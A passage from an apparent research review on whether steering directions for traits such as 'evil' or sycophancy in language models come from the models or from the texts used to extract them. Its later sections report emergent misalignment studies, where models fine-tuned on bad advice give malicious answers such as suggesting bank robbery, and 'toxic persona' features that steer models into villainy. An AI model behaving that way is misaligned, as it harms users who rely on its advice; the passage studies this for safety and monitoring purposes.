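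Directions from early Apertus checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, as in OLMo-3, and directions from later checkpoints generally had stronger effects in both families. The main exception was "evil" in Apertus. Directions extracted before 13 trillion of its roughly 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the chat model, Apertus-Instruct, whereas very early "evil" directions still worked on OLMo-3's chat model. Mismatched activation scales are unlikely to explain this, because the researchers scaled the steering strength to the model they were steering. Apertus-Instruct also responded more strongly overall than OLMo-3's chat model, so it was not generally hard to steer, and Apertus was easier to steer toward humor.

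In a second comparison, GPT-4o labeled the kinds of evil and sycophancy in the texts behind the directions. Sadism, meaning harm done for pleasure, became more common during pretraining in both models. Indirect sycophancy, in which a response avoids confronting a problematic view, declined steadily in OLMo-3 but not in Apertus.

The prompts may have contributed to the result that replicated. One of the shared "evil" descriptions portrays a man who finds satisfaction in the pain he causes, which is close to the definition of sadism. A model that got better at continuing this description would write more sadism, regardless of what it had learned about evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues say that their extraction prompts may partly explain why the mix of kinds stays so stable.

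### Different answers from the same model

The pipeline can produce different results even on the same model, so these differences between models don't necessarily reflect differences in how they represent traits.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, used the same roles and questions in 31 languages to extract, for each language, the direction that separates the default assistant from other roles in Qwen3-32B. All the directions came from one model, so they are directly comparable. The cosine with the English direction ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, with a mean of 0.743.

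Random variation between runs explains little of this. Two separate English runs agreed at 0.969 and two Swahili runs at 0.886. The judge accepted only 38% of the model's answers as full role-play in languages with little text on the web, compared with 82% in languages with the most. But the overall pattern remained when Yoo and colleagues included the answers the judge had rejected. The model may well have somewhat different assistant characters in different languages, or the machine translations may have changed the prompts. Either way, a difference this large can appear within a single model.

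Numerical precision can have a similar effect. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) extracted directions for twenty emotions from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B at 16-bit precision. It followed the protocol of an earlier study that had stored the same models' weights at 8-bit precision. Agreement between the two versions was only 0.215 for Mistral and 0.527 for Llama, where 1 is perfect agreement.

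One outlier in the same study probably reflects a measurement problem. Across five model families, the similarity matrices for 21 emotions correlated at 0.74 to 0.92, but the base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated at only about 0.20 with every other model. Its activations all point in nearly the same direction, which makes cosines between them unreliable. Jeong therefore advises against concluding that this model organizes emotions differently.

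Whether steering works can depend on the layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steered two small models to answer "Paris" where the correct answer was "London". Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect in either model, but steering at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 13 of OLMo-2-1B changed the answers. Across five sizes of the Pythia model, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of concepts that Billa could steer also rose, from 5 to 9 out of 23. These were simple factual and linguistic concepts, so the figures may not apply to traits.

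Layers could also affect the 53-trait map, because its gains are averages over layers. If steering raised a trait's score by 40 points at one of five layers and did nothing at the other four, the average gain would be 8, and the trait would count as intractable even though steering worked well at one layer.

Post-training is another possible cause. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured steering in OLMo-3 after each stage of post-training. The effects for "evil" and "sycophantic" fell at direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but the same directions still had some effect afterward. A weak response to steering may therefore mean that post-training has made the model less likely to express a trait that it still represents.

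### Separating the model's contribution from the texts'

One way to find the source of a difference is to vary the model and the texts independently. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) did this for emotions in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each wrote a set of stories about 171 emotions, and each model then read both sets. The researchers correlated the main components of each model's emotion directions with human ratings of the emotion words for *valence* (how pleasant an emotion is) and *arousal* (how intense it is).

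For valence, the best layer in each of the four combinations had a correlation between 0.72 and 0.83, but the depth of that layer depended on the model. In Apertus, valence was nearly absent from the first half of the network and then rose sharply. In Gemma, it peaked at layer 13 or 16 out of 42 and later weakened. The pattern was the same for both sets of stories, so the difference very likely comes from the models.

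The arousal result depended instead on which model wrote the stories. The correlation never exceeded 0.21 in either model with Apertus's stories, but reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma with Gemma's stories. If each model had read only its own stories, Gemma would have seemed to represent arousal much better than Apertus. If both had read only Apertus's stories, both would have seemed to barely represent arousal, and the stories would have caused that similarity.

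None of the three trait and role comparisons crossed models with prompt sets in this way. Because the materials were shared, the differences probably come from the models, but the cause could be a tendency to refuse, a different best layer or a different style of post-training.

### Why failures do not vouch for the successes

The pipeline's failures rule out strict circularity, because a strictly circular test could never fail. They make the successes more credible only if artifacts fail the test more often than real trait structure does.

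Suppose, for example, that models refuse to write the examples for one trait in ten, whether or not the trait has real structure. The earlier invented pass rates of 95% for real structure and 90% for an artifact would fall to 85.5% and 81%, but their ratio would still be 1.06. The test would fail much more often, but a pass would be just as strong evidence of real structure as before. A failure would be weaker evidence against it, cutting the odds of real structure by about a quarter instead of half.

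The same reasoning applies to early checkpoints that cannot write coherent text. The pipeline needs a model that can and will produce the examples, whether it captures a trait or only an instructed style of writing.

Failures that occur after the model has written suitable examples are more interesting. The four intractable generic traits in gpt-oss-20b appear to be failures of this kind, since "evil" is the only trait for which Zeng and colleagues report having no examples. They suggest that a difference in instructed text does not guarantee a direction that steers, which weakens the premise that an artifact would usually pass. But directions for real traits might fail just as often for the same reasons, such as a poor choice of layers. To find out, researchers would need to run the pipeline on contrasts they know to be artifacts and compare the failure rates. Zeng and colleagues did not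 even include random directions as a control.

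## If models given the same texts arrange traits in the same way, whose arrangement is it?

Some of the closest agreement between model families concerns the relations claim, that the same traits lie near or far from one another in each family. Some studies of this claim give every model the same texts. Two models could then agree because each has organized the traits in the same way, or because the texts already contain the pattern and any competent reader would pick it up.

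### Comparing tables of cosines

The similarity matrix for n traits contains n(n − 1)/2 different cosines, one for each pair of traits. To compare two models, researchers list these cosines in the same order for both and correlate the lists. Neuroscientists call the method *representational similarity analysis*.

Suppose the cosines in one model are 0.8 for evil and cruel, 0.3 for cruel and rude, and 0.1 for evil and rude. In another model they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05. The values differ, but the pairs come in the same order, so the Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, is 1. The Pearson correlation, which uses the values, is also almost 1.

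One correlation for the whole table can be high even when the models place a few traits very differently. Some studies therefore also compare each trait's *similarity profile*, meaning its cosines with all the other traits.

### The Feature Stories map

Scherbakov and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind. They used language models to help write a one- or two-sentence description of each of 1,036 pairs of opposites. One pair contrasts genuine goal pursuit with reward hacking, or exploiting the way success is scored instead of doing the task. Two language models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, turned each description into matched stories that share a setup but portray opposite sides. The stories cover five languages and ten genres, from diaries to news reports. The dataset, Feature Stories, has 2,072,000 stories and cost about $500 to generate.

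Six models then read the stories: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each direction is a difference in means, computed without the first 50 tokens of every story.

Scherbakov and colleagues compared similarity matrices only for the three instruction-tuned models. The matrices agreed strongly at every depth tested in the middle third of the networks. The median concept's similarity profile had a Spearman correlation of 0.987 between models, averaged over the three model pairs, and 90% of concepts scored above 0.967. "Setting boundaries" and "active listening" exceeded 0.994. Concepts about procedure had the lowest correlations, including "exact closed-form solution" at 0.868 and "working backward from the goal" at 0.896.

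Related concepts also formed similar groups across the models. The concepts in Qwen's "cooperation and compromise" group had an average cosine with one another of 0.76 in Qwen, 0.71 in Llama and 0.74 in Gemma, compared with about 0.07 for random groups of the same size. The six main axes along which the concepts vary also matched one for one, and the concepts' positions along them correlated at 0.93 to 0.99.

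Scherbakov and colleagues write that the results "suggest that the shared geometry reflects the story contrasts" rather than the choice of model, layer or prompt format. They also conclude that any one of the three models can stand in for the others on broad questions about which concepts are neighbors, "removing the need for cross-model validation".

These conclusions are compatible, but together they weaken the case that the agreement reveals something about the models. If the stories produce the geometry, any model that represents them well will reproduce it, so one model is enough to measure it. Every model will also reproduce any flaw in the stories, so validation on a second model could not reveal the flaw.

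### How much the words could explain

The "story contrasts" could be differences in vocabulary or in what the stories describe. Scherbakov and colleagues ran several tests of the simpler possibility, that the directions mostly track words.

They first checked how well word counts alone, without a language model, separate the two sides of each pair. They turned 200 English stories per side into frequencies of words and two-word phrases, giving more weight to rarer ones. They then took the difference between the two sides' mean frequencies and used it to score held-out stories. The result is an *AUROC*, the probability that a random story from the concept's side scores higher than a random story from the opposite side. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

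Using word counts, the median AUROC was 0.986, and 92% of the pairs exceeded 0.90. For example, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. Removing the 107 most common function words, such as articles and prepositions, lowered the median only to 0.984. Directions from model activations, computed with 128 stories per side, reached medians of 0.985 to 0.997 on stories in all five languages. The two tests used different stories, but word counts scored so high that the models could do little better.

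Words are less useful for making some distinctions that matter for AI safety. The AUROC was 0.834 for truthfulness against lying and 0.719 for egoism against altruism, because both sides of each pair use similar vocabulary.

Word overlap also predicts how quickly a direction stabilizes as more stories are added. When the two sides of a pair use similar words, directions computed from separate batches of stories are less alike. The similarity of the two sides' word frequencies, computed without any model, had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.65 with this effect. Largely the same concepts converged quickly across models, with correlations of 0.906 to 0.955, but this similarity may partly reflect the texts rather than the models.

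A masking experiment suggests the opposite. For ten pairs, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 30 most distinctive words of each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" or "place", then extracted the directions again in Qwen3-8B. Eight of the ten new directions had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The other two were "universalism" at 0.91 and "utilitarian push" at 0.78. Masking 60 other words left all the cosines at 0.98 or above.

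So most of these directions do not depend on a short list of telltale words. They could still depend on vocabulary more broadly, since a story about an apology contains many words that a story about a cover-up doesn't. Running the word-count classifier on the masked stories would be a useful check. If it still separated the two sides almost perfectly, the masking would have removed too little to separate the effect of words from the effect of meaning. Scherbakov and colleagues don't report that check, and their experiment covers only one model.

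They also compared the 20 words that each direction most promotes in different models. They measured overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of words on both lists divided by the number of distinct words across the two. The average was 0.028 for the same concept, against 0.001 for unrelated concepts. Two lists of 20 words sharing one word have an index of 1/39, or about 0.026, so the same-concept average is equivalent to roughly one shared word in 20.

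This is weaker evidence than it first appears that the models agree on something deeper than words. The lists contain many word fragments and foreign words, and models split text into tokens differently, so the index understates how close the lists are in meaning. For "instant gratification", Qwen's list includes "fast" and "immediately", Llama's has "fast" and "immedi", and Gemma's has "immediate" and "cepat", Indonesian for "fast". The lists also show how a direction affects a model's output, whereas the worry is about what the stories contribute.

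The same stories led to lists with different mixes of writing systems in the three models. In Qwen, 376 directions promoted tokens in scripts that appear nowhere in the stories. Each model therefore added something to its directions that did not come from the texts, even though the relations among the directions were nearly identical in all three.

### The comparison with the texts alone

A more direct test would build a similarity matrix from the stories themselves. Scherbakov and colleagues had the data to do this, because their word-count test produces a difference vector for each of the 1,036 pairs. The cosines between those vectors would form a matrix made without Qwen, Llama or Gemma. If honesty and humility were close together in it, it would be because their stories use similar words. The paper reports no such matrix, so we don't know how closely the models' matrices resemble one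 made from word counts.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* how misleading this omission can be. They compared pairs of image-recognition networks by giving each pair the same 20 pictures and measuring how similarly the two networks related the pictures to one another. One pair was a trained network and a copy trained further on similar images. For the other pair, they scrambled both networks by adding large random numbers to every weight. In the first layer, the scrambled pair scored 0.99, higher than the related pair's 0.95.

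The scrambled networks agreed because pictures that look alike still produced similar activations in both. To correct for this, Cui and colleagues computed a similarity matrix from the raw pictures, used it to predict each network's matrix, and subtracted the prediction. The scores fell to 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the related pair, which is the expected order.

The size of this effect does not carry over to trait directions, because the problem is worst in early layers and trait directions usually come from the middle of a model. In a larger test on networks with eight blocks of layers, the correction helped in the early blocks, but in the last four the measure did not reliably distinguish related networks from random ones, with or without the correction. But the example shows that a correlation close to 1 can come entirely from shared inputs.

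For language models, the same idea leads to a *partial correlation*, which estimates how strongly two models' tables agree once we account for what both share with the text table:

r(A, B given T) = [r(A, B) − r(A, T) × r(B, T)] / √[(1 − r(A, T)²)(1 − r(B, T)²)]

Here A and B are the two models' tables and T is the table built from the texts.

Suppose that two models' tables correlate at 0.95, and that each correlates with the text table at 0.90. If the texts were the only source of agreement, we would expect the models' tables to correlate at 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81. The partial correlation is (0.95 − 0.81) / 0.19, or 0.74, so the models share a good deal beyond the text table. If the models' tables correlate at 0.85 instead, which is still high, the partial correlation is only 0.21, so the models share little beyond the text table.

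A figure as high as 0.987 is harder to attribute to shared vocabulary alone. If we treat it as a correlation between whole tables, and each model's table correlates with the text table at 0.90, the partial correlation is still 0.93. It falls to 0.35 if the text correlations are 0.99, and reaches zero only if they are about 0.993. Word counts are a crude summary of a story, so it would be surprising if they matched the models that closely. Vocabulary probably can't account for all of the agreement among the three models.

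That remainder need not come from the models, however, because texts differ in more than their word counts. Qwen and Llama agree at 0.951 on which concepts converge quickly, and word overlap predicts the speed at 0.649 in Qwen and 0.593 in Llama. Word overlap clearly affects convergence, yet controlling for it barely changes the agreement. The partial correlation is about 0.92, a rough estimate because the figures come from slightly different layers. Other features of the stories, such as how varied their plots are, could affect both models in the same way.

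Researchers could use a richer text table, as in some studies of related questions. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares the similarity of words inside language models with their similarity in two older systems, FastText and BERT. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) predicts the similarity of questionnaire items from surface features such as shared words, letter sequences and length, then removes the predicted part. It also tests whether the remaining structure survives paraphrasing.

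Subtracting a table of surface features leaves the meaning of the texts in the remainder. A table from BERT captures more of that meaning, but BERT is itself a language model, so subtracting its table may remove the structure that language models have in common. Even a plain word table can remove too much, since honesty and humility may share vocabulary because they are related. A high partial correlation after removing surface features would therefore be good evidence against a purely lexical explanation, but a low one would leave the question open.

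Another approach is to keep the model and change the procedure. Jeong had models from five families read the same short passages, and their emotion tables correlated at 0.74 to 0.92 across families. Jeong also extracted emotion directions from text that the models wrote themselves. The reading and writing tables for the same model correlated at only 0.355 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.091 for Mistral 7B. Tables from different families reading the same passages were thus much more similar than tables from either of these models under the two procedures.

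The two procedures in this comparison differ in their texts and also in the positions and layers from which they take activations. Still, the comparison fits the result of van der Ben and colleagues, who found that the stories determined whether either of their two models appeared to represent the intensity of emotions. In both studies, at least part of the geometry depended more on the material or the method than on the choice of model.

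### Agreement that comes from a shared average

Two lists of numbers can also look alike because of something every entry shares. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a clear example in models' answers to two-option questions. The study did not examine activations or trait directions.

Zhou and colleagues told models to answer as a particular kind of person, changed one attribute, such as tolerance for risk, and measured the shift in the odds of each answer. They did this for 57 attributes in seven pairs of models, each pair a base model and a version of it with further training. For each attribute and type of question, they calculated a *gain*, the factor by which the further training multiplied the attribute's effect.

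In six of the pairs, the two sets of gains measured under different prompt templates correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 when the calculation kept their average. After subtracting the average, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. The high correlations mostly reflected that training had increased the effects overall, and were much weaker evidence of which attributes it had affected most.

For example, suppose three attributes have gains of 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 under one template, and 1.9, 2.1 and 2.0 under another. The similarity between the two lists is 0.997. If we subtract the average of 2 from each gain, the lists become 0.1, −0.1, 0 and −0.1, 0.1, 0, which are exact opposites with a correlation of −1.

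Agreement between different pairs of models was even weaker. With the average removed, the median correlation between their gains was 0.24. Noise explains only a small part of this disagreement, since two halves of the data from the same pair agreed at 0.80 to 0.92.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the gains from one pair help predict another pair's answers to new questions. Seven pairs allow 42 such tests. In 40 of them, the borrowed pattern of gains, once rescaled, predicted worse than a single multiplier for all attributes. A more flexible version, which could drop the borrowed pattern if it didn't help, improved on the single multiplier by a median of 0.03 points on a scale where 100 is perfect prediction.

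The models had something in common, since one trained model's persona effects, after rescaling, accounted for a median of 47% of the size of another's. But in seven pairs of models, the two models did not respond in the same pattern to the same questions and personas, so shared prompts do not guarantee near-perfect agreement in behavior.

The inflation that Zhou and colleagues found can't arise in quite the same way for similarity matrices, because Pearson and Spearman correlations already subtract the average entry. But a dominant axis can have a similar effect. The largest axis in the Feature Stories map separates good from bad and accounts for 23% to 25% of the variation in each model. In Llama, "earning trust" as opposed to breaking it has a cosine of 0.90 with this axis, and "exploitation" as opposed to mutual respect has a cosine of −0.80. The axis alone contributes 0.90 × −0.80, or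 −0.72, to the cosine between the two concepts.

Any model that separates good from bad will tend to reproduce that entry, whatever else it represents about trust or exploitation. The same is true of thousands of other entries. Scherbakov and colleagues do not report how well the tables agree with the good-bad axis removed, so we can't tell how much of the 0.987 depends on it.

### A table made from human ratings

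A reference table that came from neither the prompts nor a language model would help identify where the arrangement comes from. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, built one from a website where volunteers rate fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". The data contain 77.4 million ratings from about 3.4 million anonymous participants. Two traits are close in the human table if characters who score high on one also tend to score high on the other. Tables from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.998.

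For the model's side, Geng and colleagues used a version of the standard pipeline to extract trait directions from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote scenarios, Qwen described what a person at each end of a scale would do, and GPT-4.1-mini filtered the answers. This gave one direction for each of 385 traits.

The model's table correlated with the human one at 0.765. Some of that agreement could come from near-synonyms, which any language model would place together. After Geng and colleagues removed pairs of traits that people treat as almost interchangeable, the correlation was still 0.708. Subtracting the average direction made almost no difference, but removing the largest axis reduced the correlation from 0.765 to 0.614, so that axis accounted for part of the agreement, though most of it remained.

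The human ratings also shaped the prompts given to Qwen. Qwen tended to avoid playing unpleasant traits, so Geng and colleagues told it to act as named characters, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". For each scale, they chose the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated characters, using the same ratings that produced the human table. If the same characters rate as both cunning and ambitious, Qwen would play them for both traits, which could make the two directions more similar. The human table would place the traits close together for the same reason.

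They checked this on 220 traits for which prompts without characters also gave usable directions. The correlation was 0.775 when the prompt included both the character and the trait, and 0.635 when it included only the trait. The lower figure is the better estimate of agreement that did not come partly from the ratings. It covers a more limited set of traits, because prompts without characters often produced too few usable answers for the harmful end of a scale.

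A correlation of 0.635 with an outside reference is in some ways more informative than one of 0.987 between models given the same stories. An arbitrary habit of Gemini's, such as always making clever people rude, would usually make the model's table less like the human one. The agreement therefore counts against the geometry coming only from Gemini's quirks. It does not rule out that Gemini, which was also trained on human writing, put common beliefs about personality into the scenarios.

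Geng and colleagues conclude that the structure is "latent in language", so any capable system trained on human text should recover it. They tested only one model and acknowledge that convergence across systems remains untested. If they are right, Qwen and Llama would arrange traits alike even with independently written prompts. The cross-family agreement would be real and would reflect how people write about personality, which both models learned.

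Such an arrangement may have little to do with how a model behaves. The human table records impressions of which traits go together, and a model can represent those impressions accurately without having the traits. In Jeong's results on emotions, the tables for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B correlated at 0.81, even though Qwen tends to yield on matters of fact and follows procedures inconsistently, while Llama holds firm on facts and follows procedures.

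## Do other prompt writers and other methods arrive at the same direction?

If part of what looks like a model's own representation of a trait comes from the texts used to extract it, different texts should give a different direction. Researchers can test this within a single model, where comparing directions doesn't require a fitted map. Some have changed only the prompt writer. Others have changed the kind of text or searched for directions without first describing a trait.

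### A different prompt writer

Feng and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking to write the system prompts behind their ten personality directions. To see how much the results depended on Claude, they had three much smaller models write the prompts instead, and steered Llama-3-8B with the directions from each set. They scored the results on PersonalityBench, another group's benchmark with about 90 situational questions for each Big Five trait. Steering scored 9.60 with Claude's prompts, and 9.28, 9.05 and 8.93 with prompts from the 7B, 3B and 1B versions of Qwen2.5.

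All four sets beat a one-adjective prompt without steering, which scored 8.39, so the pipeline can produce a working direction without a frontier model. But the choice of writer mattered, since only the directions from Claude's prompts beat prompting Llama with a model-written description of the trait, which scored 9.43 without steering.

Different directions can steer equally well, so these scores can't show whether the four writers' prompts produced the same direction. Feng and colleagues could have checked by computing the cosines between the directions, but they report only scores for this comparison.

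Scherbakov and colleagues do report cosines. Their two story writers each wrote 500 stories for each side of each concept pair. The researchers extracted a direction from one writer's stories and tested how well it separated the other writer's. They also measured its cosine with the direction from the other writer's stories. They ran the same tests for the five languages and ten genres, leaving out one language or genre at a time. The table gives the range of medians across Qwen, Llama and Gemma.

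| What differs between the two sets of stories | Cosine between their directions | AUROC on the stories left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random halves) | 0.994–0.995 | – |
| Language | 0.947–0.959 | 0.997–0.999 |
| Genre | 0.914–0.920 | 0.999–1.000 |
| Prompt writer | 0.865–0.873 | 0.993–0.998 |

Sampling noise can't explain the low cosine between writers, because random halves of the stories, each as large as one writer's share, agree almost perfectly. Changing the writer rotated the typical direction by about 30 degrees, compared with about 18 degrees for changing the language. Each writer also invented its own characters and situations, so the rotation between writers may reflect subject matter as well as style.

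Still, 0.87 is a high cosine for vectors with thousands of entries, since two random directions would have a cosine near 0. If each direction is the sum of a part common to both writers and an unrelated part of its own, and the unrelated parts are equally long, then a cosine of 0.87 means that the common part makes up 87% of each direction's squared length. In that case, changing the writer would preserve most of what the pipeline extracts but alter a noticeable part of it.

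### Why accuracy hides the difference

A direction can turn by 30 degrees and still separate the stories almost perfectly, as the two-entry model shows. Suppose the first entry of an activation rises with the trait and the second rises with exclamation marks. Writer A's opposite stories average (0, 0) and its trait stories average (4, 0), so its direction is (4, 0). Writer B adds exclamation marks whenever a character shows the trait, so its direction is (4, 2). The cosine between the two directions is 0.89.

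Suppose we score writer A's stories along both directions, and individual stories scatter around their group's average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each entry. Along A's direction, the two averages are 4 apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. Along B's direction, they are 3.58 apart, and the AUROC is still 0.994, because the two groups hardly overlap along either direction.

Other texts would score differently along the two directions. A text with many exclamation marks but no sign of the trait, at (0, 4), scores 0 along A's direction. Along B's direction it scores 1.79, halfway between the scores of writer A's opposite stories and trait stories. Steering with B's direction would also add exclamation marks along with the trait.

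The real directions behave similarly. With only eight stories per side, the median direction separated new stories with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, but two such directions for the same concept had a cosine below 0.5. High accuracy on held-out stories is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found a particular direction, even when another writer wrote those stories.

Scherbakov and colleagues also looked for their concepts in text that neither writer had produced. They ranked 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages by how strongly each direction responded, then had another language model check the top results. Depending on the model under study, 920 to 953 of the 1,036 concepts had at least 64 confirmed examples in one of the two collections. The directions therefore respond to more than the habits of two story writers. However, the check covered only the highest-scoring texts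 for each concept, where a strong match can hide a modest error in the direction, so it does not show how well the directions sort ordinary text.

### Another kind of text

The same stories give somewhat different directions depending on how they are presented to the model. Scherbakov and colleagues presented each story to the instruction-tuned models in three ways: as a user's message, as the assistant's reply to a short request, and as its reply to a request that named both sides of the contrast. For a typical concept, the directions agreed at about 0.94 to 0.97. Directions for concepts about the manner of an answer, such as verbosity or mentioning one's training, changed the most, while the direction for "comforting" as opposed to "tormenting" hardly changed.

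Moskvoretskii and colleagues made a larger change. They extracted an "evil" direction from the base version of OLMo-3-7B using three forms of text:

- **Description:** the prompt describes Alex's character and asks what Alex would do in some situation.
- **Dialogue:** the prompt gives example conversations, then a new one that stops just before Alex's turn.
- **Story:** the prompt gives example stories and a neutral scenario for the model to continue.

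The writers differed too. Gemini 2.5 Pro adapted the descriptions from the standard prompts, and GPT-5.1 drafted the dialogues. A version of Llama with its refusals removed drafted the stories, because frontier models often refused to write them. The researchers then edited the dialogues and stories by hand, which took so much work that they did it for only one trait.

Without steering, the model's average evil score was between 1 and 2 out of 100 on all three forms. The table shows how much each direction raised it.

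| Source of the direction | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

Every direction worked on every form, although the dialogue direction's effect on stories was not statistically significant. The form of the test mattered more than the source of the direction, since dialogues showed by far the largest effects whichever direction was used. An artifact tied to the wording of character descriptions would be unlikely to make dialogues and stories more evil, so these results are good evidence against the narrowest version of the worry.

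Yet the directions from descriptions, stories and dialogues were far apart, with every pairwise cosine below 0.5. The same was true in Apertus-8B. Some of this gap may be noise. In OLMo-3, 72% of the description pairs passed the judge's filter, but only 28% of the story pairs and 14% of the dialogue pairs did. If each form began with the usual 100 responses per side, the dialogue direction was computed from about 14 pairs, too few for a stable estimate. Comparing the directions from two separate batches of dialogues would show how much of the gap is due to the form.

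The three directions also differed in the kinds of evil they produced under steering. In OLMo-3, harm as a means to an end was the most common kind for all three, but the description direction produced more attacks by characters with wounded pride, while the dialogue direction produced more harm in the name of ideals and very little sadism. The extraction prompts may have contributed to these differences, but they did not determine the mix by themselves, because in Apertus the dialogue direction made sadism more prominent.

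The persona a model is already playing can have a similar effect. Researchers usually extract trait directions while the model acts as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) repeats the extraction after prompting the model to adopt other personas, and finds that the model encodes the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently. Where two personas' directions differ more, so do their steering effects and their accuracy as detectors. Monitoring matters most when the model has drifted into another persona, and a direction extracted from the default assistant may work less well then.

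This result complicates cross-family comparisons. If a model has different directions for assertiveness depending on the character it is playing, a shared pipeline always extracts the one its prompts evoke. Qwen and Llama could then agree in that context and still differ in others.

### Directions found without describing a trait

All the methods so far begin with someone writing down what the trait is, but a *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations alone. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild the activations as sums of a few of these directions. Researchers work out afterward what each dictionary entry, or *feature*, responds to.

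Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to study *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area starts behaving badly in others. For example, a copy of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations over part of its pretraining data. Then they ran GPT-4o and its misaligned copies on the same 44 questions and ranked the features by how much more active they were in the misaligned copies. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

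The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies made their answers less malicious. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned copy from every well-behaved one among the advice and code models examined. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm.

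The pipeline's contrastive prompts could not have produced this direction, because the autoencoder's dictionary was fixed before anyone looked for misalignment. But GPT-4o still wrote the bad advice and graded the answers against a rubric that defined misalignment, and OpenAI's o3 helped interpret the features, alongside manual inspection. The grading influenced which features the researchers selected but could not change a feature's direction, whereas a pipeline's judge affects the direction itself by filtering the texts that go into the average.

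Even the selection of features depended only partly on the 44 evaluation questions. When Wang and colleagues ranked features only by their activity on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100.

### Misalignment features in other families

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to Llama, Qwen and two generations of Gemma. They also describe earlier work by Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen, who trained autoencoders for Llama and Qwen in 2025 and reported similar findings. Arditi and Chen also co-wrote *Persona Vectors*.

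Vetter and colleagues trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice and another on good advice in the same field. Comparing the copies removes changes that come only from learning about medicine or law. They listed the 200 features per field that had increased most, read their machine-written labels, and picked about 30 candidates per model whose labels suggested themes such as jailbreaks, deception or mockery. Steering with 25 of the 126 candidates, or 20%, produced misaligned answers.

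As a control, they steered with random features from the same lists. In the three models with reported averages, the random features made 0.06% to 0.20% of answers misaligned at the best steering strength that kept answers coherent, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. So the labels contained information about what the features do.

The strongest feature differed in each model. In Gemma 3 27B, it responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, and steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned. In Gemma 2 9B, it was labeled as being about prescriptive gender morality (35%). In Llama-3.1-8B, it was propagandistic praise (25%), and in Qwen2.5-7B, a "Machiavellian strategist" (16%). Vetter and colleagues consider the Gemma 3 feature similar to GPT-4o's toxic persona, but say that successful features don't all fit a single "evil persona" pattern.

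These results support modest agreement across model families. Models from several developers contain directions that turn them malicious, and many of those directions relate to villains, manipulation or mockery. But the themes overlap partly because the researchers looked for ones that earlier studies had reported. Similar labels also don't show that two features play the same role in different models.

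Vetter and colleagues used the autoencoders that Arditi and Chen had trained for Llama and Qwen. Three of the four successful Llama features, and one of the five in Qwen, had already appeared in Arditi and Chen's work. This overlap shows that two ways of searching the same dictionary found some of the same features. Finding them in two separately trained dictionaries would be stronger evidence.

### Whether misalignment has one direction

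The toxic persona feature became more active in all of Wang and colleagues' misaligned models, which suggests that different kinds of bad training data strengthen a common direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement between directions computed as differences in means from fine-tuned models. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77 across layers, but the medical direction had a cosine of −0.04 with the insecure-code direction.

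Much of this depended on the format of the data. Li and colleagues rewrote the medical dataset as programming tasks without changing the advice in it, and trained Qwen2.5-32B on each version. The two resulting directions had an average cosine of only 0.46.

Removing a misalignment direction found in a different model could increase misalignment. Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing that model's own misalignment direction from its activations reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%.

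The two studies may be compatible. A difference in means combines everything that separates the texts, while an autoencoder splits the change into many features. Suppose the medical direction is (1, 3, 0) and the code direction is (1, 0, 3), where the first entry is a shared villain feature and the others reflect the two formats. Their cosine is only 0.1, even though both contain the same amount of the villain feature. Format differences could therefore explain the low cosines, but not why removing the code direction made the medical model worse.

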